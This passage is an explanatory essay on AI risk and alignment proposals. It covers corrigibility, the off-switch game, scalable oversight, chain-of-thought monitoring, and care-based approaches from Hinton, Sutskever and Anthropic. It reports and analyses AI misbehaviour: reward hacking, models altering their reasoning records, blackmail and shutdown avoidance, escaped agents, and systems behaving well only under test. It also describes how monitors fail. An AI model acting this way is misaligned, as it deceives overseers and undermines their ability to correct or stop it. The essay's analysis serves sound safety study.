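Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, is as worried as Hinton about AI agents, but he thinks developers could get most of the benefits of advanced AI without building agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it.

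The design has two main parts. The first, a world model, proposes explanations for the available data and gives each a probability. The second takes a question, such as whether a drug will damage the liver, and calculates the probability of each answer across all those explanations. The system treats human writing as evidence to explain. If a thousand people claim that a drug is safe, the system should record that they said so, then assess whether the drug's safety or its advertising better explains the claim. A language model trained to imitate those people could pick up their aims along with their words, which Bengio wants to avoid.

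A Scientist AI could also act as a guard for another AI agent. When the agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a simple rule would block the action if that probability was too high. The guard would not need goals of its own, but it would have to predict consequences about as well as the agent it was checking, and somebody would have to specify what counts as harm.

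A more serious difficulty is that people can easily turn a good enough question-answerer into an agent. They can ask which action is most likely to achieve some goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate these steps. So even if the design ensures that the system has no aims when it is released, it can't stop users from giving it some later.

Drexler expects ordinary engineering to produce aimless systems. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world in which a large collection of AI services together surpasses people at every task. One service might design circuits while another tests them. Each has a limited job and budget, and stops when the job is done. Such services can also carry out AI research, so even very fast progress would not require a single agent that improves itself.

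Grace's argument about time supports Drexler. Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to gather resources because its goal was to keep winning, but Grace points out that a player who cares only about her current timed game has no reason to invest in her future chess. She also thinks buyers might avoid systems that pursue goals single-mindedly, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules over staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways.

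The market has moved towards agents since she wrote this in 2022. She could then imagine an economy that mostly wanted systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. Companies now sell agents that work for hours on their own. The essayist Gwern Branwen predicted this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that systems which choose their own next steps would outperform those that wait for a person to choose. Most of these agents still work on bounded tasks, so Drexler could be right about the scope of their goals even though customers want more autonomy than he suggests.

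LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, accepts that advanced systems will have goals and wants to build limits into them. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine will not have it unless someone puts it there. Their argument counters the fear of machines with human ambitions, but it does not rule out instrumental convergence, in which a system without that wish could still seek power as a means to its other goals.

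LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system that uses a model of the world to predict the results of several courses of action. It gives each result a penalty, then takes the course with the lowest total. Engineers can write some of these penalties directly and prevent training from changing them. One of LeCun's examples is a household robot with a rule against swinging its arms while it holds a knife near people. The robot would check every plan against the rule before moving. Fine-tuning a language model, by contrast, makes bad behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out.

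The rule is only as reliable as the robot's learned ability to recognise people and knives. Engineers can describe a dangerous arm movement fairly precisely. They would have much more trouble writing a rule against misleading a voter, and a capable planner would tend to find actions the rule didn't cover. LeCun also thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. If he is wrong, the systems that matter most will lack his safeguards, because the leading companies are building theirs on language models.

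### Whether the forecasts have evidence behind them

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes chips used to train and run many of the most powerful AI models, rejects forecasts of catastrophe. In a September 2026 interview described in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* quotes him as putting the chance that the world ends in 2030 at 0%.

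He gave a fuller argument to the journalist Ezra Klein later that month. According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), Klein asked about Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of societal destruction, and Huang replied that it had no basis in research. He recalled that Hinton had once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, which turned out to be bad advice. Huang attributes the escape of OpenAI's agents to two engineering problems. The testers had not isolated the agents properly, and nobody had specified which ways of reaching the objective were off limits.

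Hinton answered in October, telling CNN that nobody could accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed before, and that Nvidia had a commercial interest in rapid development, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reports that he told the Guardian he gives numbers to convey how serious the risk is, because a person who heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing would not get on it. He also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Huang held to his position, telling an audience in Berlin on 22 October that claims about the end of civilisation were invented to win headlines, as Lianhe Zaobao's *驳AI毁灭人类论 黄仁勋：纯属虚构以此博眼球* reports.

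Huang is right that the 10% is not a measurement. Hinton doesn't claim it is, and Christiano says his own figures aren't measurements either. But no measurement supports 0%. Hinton's mistake about radiologists is a fair reason to discount his sense of timing, though it was about how soon machines would replace a profession, not whether people could control them. Huang's financial interest is a reason to check his arguments, but it doesn't refute them.

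The two men may be closer on policy than their language suggests. Huang told Klein that if laboratories cannot contain their experiments, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down", and he supports outside safety auditors. Dina writes that, by Huang's account, Nvidia spends about 80% of its effort verifying its designs, while most AI laboratories put 80% into capability. Applying Nvidia's approach to AI would require the builder to show that a product works before selling it, and a lack of proof that it is dangerous would not be enough. Chip engineers can meet that standard because they have an exact specification to test against, but nobody has such a specification for an AI system's aims.

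Huang told Fortune that AI was "completely in our control" and that better containment and monitoring could have prevented the incidents so far, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*. These statements are consistent only if control means being able to contain a system, even if the people responsible fail to do so. When Klein raised a letter in which more than 1,300 laboratory employees said that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone, Huang replied that nobody was forcing companies to release untested products. No law requires them to, but his reply does not address the competitive pressure the employees described.

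In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from 233 entries in two large databases of scholarly journals. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Some papers assumed that machines would become conscious and treated this as the moment when people would lose control. Few considered who owns the computers or what political conditions an uncontrolled AI would need.

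This is good evidence that much of the journal literature is weak. It is less informative about the strongest arguments, because people in this field often publish in books, on blogs and at conferences, and the search ended in September 2024. Bareis and colleagues say that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. A shortage of evidence for catastrophe therefore can't show that people will keep control. An argument for that has to show how they would do it.

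### Designing a system that accepts correction

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, sets out what a correctable system would have to do. It must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure such as the off switch breaks, the system should repair it or tell the programmers. It must also preserve their ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

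It is hard to set rewards so that a system will shut down when asked but won't try to influence whether it is asked. Suppose a system gets 100 points for finishing its task and 10 for shutting down when somebody presses a button. It gains 90 points if it stops people from pressing the button. If the designers raise the reward for shutdown to 150, the system gains 50 points by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

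Armstrong's proposal, called utility indifference, adjusts the rewards so that the system's expected reward is the same whether or not its shutdown button is pressed. The system then has no reason to prevent the press or to provoke it, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If the button's cable breaks and repairing it would lose the system one point, the system will leave it broken, because it scores the same with or without a working button. Soares and colleagues found that no proposal they examined met all of their requirements.

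Another approach, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggested in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), is to train an agent to have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Such an agent could prefer an hour of good work to an hour of bad work, but it would have no preference between running for one hour and running for two, so it would not give anything up to delay shutdown. Thornley and colleagues have trained small agents to behave roughly this way in grid worlds, which are far less complicated than the tasks given to language models.

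Christiano was more hopeful in a 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*. He suggested that a roughly corrigible system would help its developers make it more corrigible, because it would want them to find its flaws. Developers would then not need to get the disposition exactly right at the start. Yudkowsky disagrees. He thinks that accepting correction conflicts with pursuing any goal effectively, so a more capable system would tend to lose the disposition. Neither had a superhuman system to test, and experiments in small grid worlds can't show which of them is right.

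### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell looked for a system with its own reason to accept shutdown. They modeled a robot whose goal is to satisfy one person's preferences, but which is unsure what those preferences are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to stop it.

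Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, it expects

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so it expects

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot therefore does best by letting the person control the switch. The extra 4 points come from the information in the person's decision.

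Real people make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the person decides wrongly, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*.

This equals 2 when *e* is 0.4. The robot should defer if the person is wrong less than 40% of the time, but above that rate it does better by acting at once.

The robot's confidence determines this limit. If it gives the action a probability *p* of being good, and *p* is at least one half, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*), so deferring is better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts.

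| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Gain from deferring | Judge's error rate above which deferring loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain about an action gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge, and it expects to lose by deferring to anyone who might be wrong. This is harmless if its certainty is justified, because it then does what the person wants anyway, but dangerous if it is mistaken. Suppose a good action gains 10 points and a bad one loses 10. The robot is sure that an action is good when the true chance is only 60%, and it believes that the person errs 1% of the time. It calculates that deferring is worth 9.9 points and acting is worth 10, so it acts. At the true odds, deferring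 is worth 5.9 points and acting is worth only 2.

Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that this can happen when designers give a system the wrong assumptions about how people's behaviour reveals their wishes. The system can study people for a long time and become confident but wrong about what they want. Yudkowsky has raised a related problem, which he calls fully updated deference. Once a system has learned all it can from people, their attempts to stop it give it no new information.

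Both problems get worse as systems improve. A more capable system would usually be better at predicting what people want, so the judge's permitted error rate would fall towards zero while human judgement stayed much the same. Russell answers in *Human Compatible* (2019) that human preferences are so complicated and changeable that a well-designed machine should never become certain of them. This is plausible for large questions, such as how to reorganise an economy, but less so for the many small decisions an agent makes in a day. The game also assumes that the robot already wants what the person wants, which training would have to instil.

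### Supervising a stronger system

Scalable oversight is meant to let supervisors notice when something is wrong with a system, which they must do before they can correct it. The main reason for hope is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, most people can check a completed sudoku that they could not have solved.

Researchers have tried several ways to widen the range of work that people can check. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists methods such as having a model criticise its own answers and training models on human judgements so that they can help assess stronger models. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

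Early experiments were encouraging. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people difficult questions and an unreliable AI assistant to talk to. The people did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. But these judges were at a disadvantage because they had less information than the debaters, while supervisors of a superintelligence would also be less able to reason about the information they had.

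Joshua Engels and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked how oversight changes as that gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and it borrows the Elo ratings used in chess. If the overseer has rating *A* and the opponent has rating *B*, the overseer's chance of winning is

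1/(1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

With equal ratings, each side has a 50% chance of winning. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of games, and one 800 points behind wins about 1%.

General ability differs from skill at oversight, so Engels and colleagues rated each model separately on overseeing and on evading oversight in each game. They expected these ratings to stay flat while a model was too weak to play, rise with general ability, and level off once the model had mastered the game. After testing this idea on a version of Nim, a simple game, they ran four contests between language models. In Mafia, players try to identify a hidden enemy from conversation. In Debate, one model argues for the right answer and another for a wrong one. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and the other looks for it. In Wargames, a simulated AI system tries to escape from the people and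 systems containing it.

They then studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted checker of the next. When the strongest system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimated these chances that the whole process would succeed:

| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
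| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fell further for larger gaps. Even the best result was only slightly above 50 percent, which is far too low for a system that could do irreversible damage.

Adding more steps helps only up to a point, because every step has to succeed. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage. The overseer then has a 50% chance of successfully checking a system 400 points stronger in one step. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. The overall chance falls to 56% with three steps and 52% with four. If the overseer has no advantage, splitting the gap in two lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%. Designing tasks that favour the overseer therefore helps more than adding layers of checking.

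The games leave out things that could make real oversight easier or harder. The opponent in a game always tries to win, while a real system might not try to deceive anyone. Developers can also examine a model's internal workings, test it repeatedly and refuse to use it if they remain unsure. But a game has fixed rules and ends with a clear winner, whereas a supervisor may never learn that a deception succeeded. A deployed system would also have many chances to cause harm. If an overseer catches 99% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of catching all of a hundred is about 37%. No one can be sure, either, that a curve fitted to existing models will hold for a superintelligence.

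### Reading a model's reasoning

Supervisors currently have another advantage, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A person or a weaker model can read this text, called a chain of thought, and look for signs of bad intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to watch for reward hacking by another that was doing programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of cases when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions.

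Written reasoning is useful evidence only if it reflects how the model reached its decision. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning may be more revealing on harder tasks, which a model can't complete without writing down intermediate steps. In a 2025 paper, Tomek Korbak and colleagues called monitoring a model's written reasoning a "fragile opportunity" because new training methods or designs could take it away.

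In September 2026, OpenAI said that reading a model's reasoning is becoming a weaker check. According to Financial Express, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, spoke that month about an incident in which OpenAI found evidence that models had altered their own chains of thought. A record that a model can change is poor evidence of what the model was doing. Supervisors can still watch what a system does, but in Baker and colleagues' experiment, the monitor that saw only actions missed four in ten cases of cheating, even though the researchers knew what kind of misconduct to look for.

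## The case for making systems care about us

Hinton expects a superintelligence to get around the monitors, off switches and restricted permissions that people would use to control it. Since August 2025 he has argued that developers should stop trying to keep such a system submissive and should instead make it care about people. Other researchers have proposed versions of this idea that differ in whom the system should care about and how much control people should keep.

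### Hinton's mother and baby

Hinton made the proposal at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Egan's CNN article *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports his remarks. Hinton said that any smart agent will soon acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. He thinks technology companies are wrong to hope they can stay dominant over such agents, because the agents could manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

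In October 2026 he explained the comparison at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports that he said a mother is far more capable than her baby, yet its crying can determine what she does because her instincts push her to attend to it. He compared present AI to a tiger cub that may eat its owners when it grows up. He thinks AI is too useful to get rid of, so he wants developers to build something more like the mother.

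Hinton argues that a system able to delete its concern for people by rewriting its own code would not want to. He compares it to a mother whose baby cries at night. She may long for sleep, but she would not choose to lose her maternal instincts, because she knows the baby would suffer. He makes the same argument in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, an interview from December 2025, and adds that the care would be unconditional and that people may have to accept a system they do not control.

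Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot also applies to a caring system, which would protect its care because a later version without it would help fewer people. Only experiments can settle whether trained systems guard their values in this way. If they do, a system with slightly defective care would guard the defect just as firmly, so developers would have to get the care right before the system became able to defend it.

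Hinton told the Las Vegas audience only that "most" such systems would keep the instinct. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he said in a Toronto talk that the caring systems would protect people from the rogue ones. That fits poorly with his own remark that an attacker needs to succeed only once. If 990 of a thousand superintelligent systems kept caring about people and held most of the world's computing power, they might contain the other ten, but they would be much less help once one of the ten had released an engineered virus. Copies of a single model would also share its flaws, so they might all fail together.

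Hinton offers no technical method for making AI systems care about people. In Las Vegas he said it wasn't clear to him how anyone could do it, and in Toronto he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". Later, in a lecture at the Technical University of Vienna, reported in News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026), he recommended curating training data so that a system first learns what good behaviour is. In November he told Channel 4 News that developers should train systems to behave well rather than to pursue their goals at any cost, according to 24 Chasa. Neither suggestion explains how to tell a system that has learnt to care from one that has only learnt to behave well. Hinton himself warned at Starmus of a "Volkswagen effect", in which a system recognises a test and behaves well until it ends, as the company's cars did in emissions tests.

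### How well the comparison holds

A baby controls its mother only in a weak sense. It has none of the five abilities on Aguirre's list, from understanding her plans to switching her off. Crying works because she already wants to help. If she decides the baby needs an injection, it will get one however much it cries. The example is good evidence that a weak being can be safe with a much stronger one, but not that it can control the stronger one. Hinton seems to accept this. He has said that an assistant is someone you can fire and that "you can't fire your mother", as quoted by Boran (2026) in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*. For someone who thinks people will lose control anyway, the baby's position may still be the best available.

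Babies also grow up, and parents care for them partly by preparing them to manage on their own. Eventually they can ignore their parents' advice, but people would never catch up with a superintelligence in this way. According to one of Hinton's slides in Toronto, the system should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential", which would leave them permanently in the position of children.

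Then there is the matter of where maternal care comes from. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping a relative tends to spread when

*r* × *B* > *C*,

where *B* is the benefit to the relative, *C* is the cost to the helper, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. Between a mother and her child *r* is one half. Between a person and a machine it is zero, so nothing in this explanation gives a machine a reason to look after anyone. Hinton's defenders can reply that adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes. The rule explains how care arose, and doesn't restrict whom a creature can care about once it has the capacity. Training might do for a machine what selection did for mammals. That reply is fair, but it leaves the mother as an example of the desired result, with no bearing on whether training can produce it.

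Real maternal care is not unconditional either. In *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974), Robert Trivers considered a mother who can give one child something extra, such as more milk, with a benefit *B* to that child and a cost *C* to the children she will have later. She is equally related to all of them, so selection favours giving the milk as long as *B* exceeds *C*. The child shares only half its genes with a full sibling, so selection favours a child that counts its siblings' loss at half and keeps demanding milk until *B* falls to *C*/2. When *B* is between *C*/2 and *C*, the child wants milk that its mother has evolved to refuse. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy collected grimmer cases in *Mother Nature* (1999), including mothers who lacked food or help and abandoned their infants.

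Developers wouldn't have to copy the limits of a mother's care into an AI system, which has no future children to save milk for. But a system caring for eight billion people would constantly face conflicting claims, and telling it to care wouldn't settle whose should take priority.

### Dignity, paternalism and the word "mother"

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs World Labs and is an old friend of Hinton's, told CNN the day after his Las Vegas talk that he had framed the matter wrongly. She called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should be asked, or should choose, to let go of their dignity.

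Li was speaking of AI as a powerful tool, whereas Hinton's argument is about systems that are no longer tools. Her principle includes no method for keeping human agency alongside a system that plans better than any human. It is still relevant, because people could lose that agency even if Hinton's scheme worked exactly as he hopes. They could be healthy, safe and fond of their guardian while deciding nothing that mattered, and many would think the benefits weren't worth that loss. Hinton can answer that this is better than extinction, but that answer is enough only if there are no other alternatives. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, think people can survive and keep their authority.

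The loss could also go further than Li describes. A system that wanted people to live long and healthy lives would have a reason to stop them from drinking alcohol, riding motorcycles and climbing mountains. It would have no ill will, but it would have the power to enforce its decisions. The usual reply is that good parents let their children take risks, so developers could build respect for people's choices into the system's care. They probably should, but respect and care conflict when people want to do something that could harm them, so someone has to decide in advance how much harm a person may choose. If Hinton is right that the system would never want to alter its care, a mistake about that limit would be very hard to undo.

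Marie Boran, a technology columnist, calls the metaphor sexist, though she accepts that Hinton may not intend it to be. In her view, it assumes that care is feminine, that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women, and that mothers should be held responsible by default. She adds that maternal instinct is itself a contested idea that poorly fits the varied realities of pregnancy and caregiving. Hinton could drop the word "maternal" and keep the structure of his argument, since fathers, adoptive parents and nurses also attend to people weaker than themselves. But the argument would be somewhat less persuasive, because care that depends on circumstances, practice and other people's help sounds much harder to engineer than a single powerful instinct.

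Boran also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. On this view, a machine could at best simulate caring, and Boran thinks a simulation guarantees nothing once incentives change. People need a superintelligence's concern for them to guide its choices, and whether that requires hormones is an open question, so the point about chemistry matters less than it seems. The point about incentives is much stronger, because a system that cares about people only while doing so serves its goals will stop when it can achieve them by other means.

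Boran would rather have governance and accountability, and she points out that a narrow and privileged group of people builds these systems for whoever pays them. Hinton supports regulation alongside his own idea. He told Channel 4 News that the race should slow down, and that nobody should let AI systems build their own successors without strict rules and reliable safeguards. Such rules would still need a standard for what makes a system safe, and Hinton proposes that it should care about people.

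### Sutskever's care for sentient life

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company named after its only intended product. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he complained that the whole industry had locked on to one idea, AI that improves itself. He thinks it would be better to build AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically".

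Sutskever suggests that concern for all sentient beings may be easier to instil in an AI than concern for humans alone, for two reasons. He expects the AI to be sentient itself, so concern for sentient beings would include its own kind. He also thinks that brains model other creatures with the same circuits they use to model themselves, because this is most efficient, and that empathy emerges as a result. He mentions mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. He also cites human empathy for animals, which people feel without separate training. By this reasoning, making a system care only about humans would mean restricting its concern to a species other than its own.

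Each step is open to doubt. Sutskever gives no argument that future systems will be sentient. In a *Nature* commentary of October 2026, described in IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block deny that present systems are conscious, though this does not rule out consciousness in later designs. Shared circuits would also explain understanding others better than they would explain kindness towards them. A confidence trickster, for example, is better at his work if he can imagine how his victim feels. Sutskever also allows that human empathy for animals may not be big enough. Hinton told his audience in Tenerife that people think themselves cleverer than chickens and therefore grant them no rights. If a superintelligence felt for people only what people feel for chickens, shared circuits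 would have done little to protect people.

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Marc Carauleanu and colleagues fine-tuned language models so that their internal activity when processing sentences about someone else looked more like their activity for sentences about themselves. They then tested the models in a scenario where they could mislead a burglar about which room held a valuable object. One small model's rate of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2%. This is some evidence that the overlap can usefully change behaviour. However, honesty towards a burglar is a strange proxy for care, because it could harm the owner of the valuables.

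Patel objected that if AI systems are sentient, there may be trillions of them and eventually quadrillions, so humans would make up a tiny part of the sentient life that the system cares about. Eight billion people would be about 0.8% of a population that included a trillion AIs, and about 0.0008% if there were a quadrillion. A system that weighed all of them equally could sacrifice human interests while still caring about everyone. Whether it should weigh them equally depends on what is owed to animals and digital minds. But the proposal is a poor way to keep people in charge, and Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He said that it had merit and belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider.

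More fundamentally, he worries that a very powerful system that single-mindedly pursued even a sensible aim, such as care for sentient life, might produce results people wouldn't like. He would therefore want to cap the power of the strongest systems, but he isn't sure how. He also thinks a system's grasp of human values is fragile, perhaps because today's models generalise much less reliably than people do. And he thinks nobody yet knows how to build the kind of AI he is talking about.

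Even evolution's success puzzles him. He can see how genes might make people enjoy a smell, by wiring the sensor for it to the neurons that signal reward. He can't see how they make people care about their standing with others, which no sensor detects and the brain has to work out from many clues. He once wondered whether genes mark a place in the brain and make people care about whatever activates it. He dropped the idea because children who lose half of their brain still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. This is also a problem for Hinton, because although mothers prove that some process can instil deep concern for another being, engineers cannot copy a process that nobody understands.

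If the first several very powerful systems did care about sentient life, Sutskever thinks things could go well "at least for quite some time". He worries that eventually everyone will have a loyal AI that earns their money, argues for them in politics and sends them a short report, which they approve without taking part in anything themselves. This is close to what Li fears would happen with an AI that acts like a mother. The only lasting solution Sutskever could offer was for people to become partly AI through brain implants, so that they would understand whatever their systems understood, and he told Patel he didn't like it.

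### Shear's collaborative relationships

Emmett Shear was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023 and now runs Softmax, an AI alignment company. At the Las Vegas conference he said that some models' attempts to blackmail people or avoid shutdown didn't surprise him and would keep happening. He thinks developers would do better to build collaborative relationships between people and AI systems than to instil human values in those systems. Softmax calls its approach organic alignment and compares it to the way cells cooperate in a body.

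Collaboration has an obvious attraction, which is that neither side has to be a parent. Whether it lasts depends on what each side gains from it, and a standard model from game theory makes the condition exact. Suppose an AI system and its human partners deal with each other repeatedly. In each round the system gets *R* if both cooperate and a larger amount *T* if it cheats while they cooperate. Once it has cheated, they stop cooperating, and it gets a smaller amount *P* in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *d*, steady cooperation pays at least as well as cheating when

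*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the system should cooperate if there is at least a 50% chance of another round. If the system becomes more capable and does better without human help, *P* rises. The chance of another round must then be at least 67% when *P* is 2, and 80% when *P* is 2.5. Once *P* reaches 3, the system gets as much alone as it does in partnership, and only the certainty of another round would be enough to keep it cooperating. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about governments that no longer need their citizens' taxes.

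Shear could fairly object that this treats a relationship as a series of bargains. Friends often stay loyal when it no longer benefits them, because the friendship has changed what they want. A cell in a healthy body doesn't calculate whether to cooperate either. But if collaboration is supposed to change what the system wants, it is a way of producing care, and Shear's view is closer to Hinton's than it sounds. The comparison with cells also has an exception in cancer, which begins when one cell stops cooperating and multiplies, even though it shares nearly all its genes with its neighbours.

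### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic relies on both care and control. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, the company describes the character it tries to give its Claude models and explains why it rejected two simpler designs. A system trained only to conform might refuse to help build a biological weapon because its maker forbids it, without caring about the people the weapon would kill. If it stopped conforming, it would have no other reason to behave decently. A system that acted only on its own idea of what is right could impose its mistakes on everyone.

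Anthropic wants Claude to care about the people it deals with and those its actions affect, and also to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. If training leaves Claude with bad values, its acceptance of oversight is meant to let people correct them, which Anthropic calls "insurance against failures to instill other values well". If Claude comes to reject oversight, Anthropic hopes it would still treat people decently.

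Claude can accept oversight without obeying every order. It may argue, and may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown and retraining. If thieves stole the model, or if Anthropic itself were guilty of extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but even then it should not fight back in those ways. Anthropic wants Claude to follow these rules whether or not it agrees with the reasons for them, since otherwise a flaw in its values or a clever argument could lead it to make an exception. The company admits that Claude would therefore hold back even where resistance would be right. It presents the policy as suited to a period when nobody can verify an AI's values, and it intends to allow more autonomy as trust grows.

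Hinton and Anthropic disagree about whether people should be able to change a system's values. Hinton counts on the system refusing, as a mother would, to let anyone take away its instinct to care. Anthropic wants Claude to let authorized people retrain it, even though retraining could change what it cares about. This makes Claude's values less permanent than Hinton would want, but it gives Anthropic a chance to correct mistakes. That seems like the better choice while developers can't tell good values from a good imitation of them. However, it also allows whoever runs the company to change good values, which is close to the danger that worries Casper. It is also difficult to make a system that both cares about others and accepts shutdown, because caring can itself be a reason to resist. Yudkowsky would expect that conflict to grow as the system became more capable.

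Training a system both to have good values and to accept oversight gives more protection if the two safeguards fail independently. Suppose each has a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both happen 4% of the time. If one underlying fault causes both, they happen together 20% of the time and the second safeguard adds nothing. Complete independence is unlikely, because the same company trains both dispositions with the same methods and checks them with similar tests. A model that had only learnt to please its graders could appear both caring and correctable. A shutdown mechanism outside the model is probably a better backup than a second trained disposition, because it shares fewer of the model's possible faults. Even if a model fully accepts correction, somebody must notice what is wrong with it before it can be corrected.

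## The view that greater intelligence brings moral concern by itself

Hinton, Sutskever and Anthropic all assume that somebody has to build concern for others into an AI system. Some philosophers think a superintelligence might instead acquire it by reasoning well. On this view, some moral claims are true, and people can discover them by thinking, much as they discover mathematical truths. A better reasoner would discover more of them and make fewer mistakes, and a rational agent acts on what it discovers. A superintelligence would therefore treat others better than people do.

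The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attribute to him the view that greater rationality brings better insight into what is moral and a stronger motive to do it. They also cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who pointed out in 2010 that if Kant was right, an intelligence explosion could also bring a moral one. Chalmers leaned towards David Hume, who thought that reason alone does not motivate anyone.

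### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the opposing view the orthogonality thesis. It holds that a system's intelligence is separate from its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A satnav finds the quickest route equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car, and making it better at finding routes doesn't change which destinations it accepts. Bostrom allows minor exceptions. For example, a very simple system couldn't store a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

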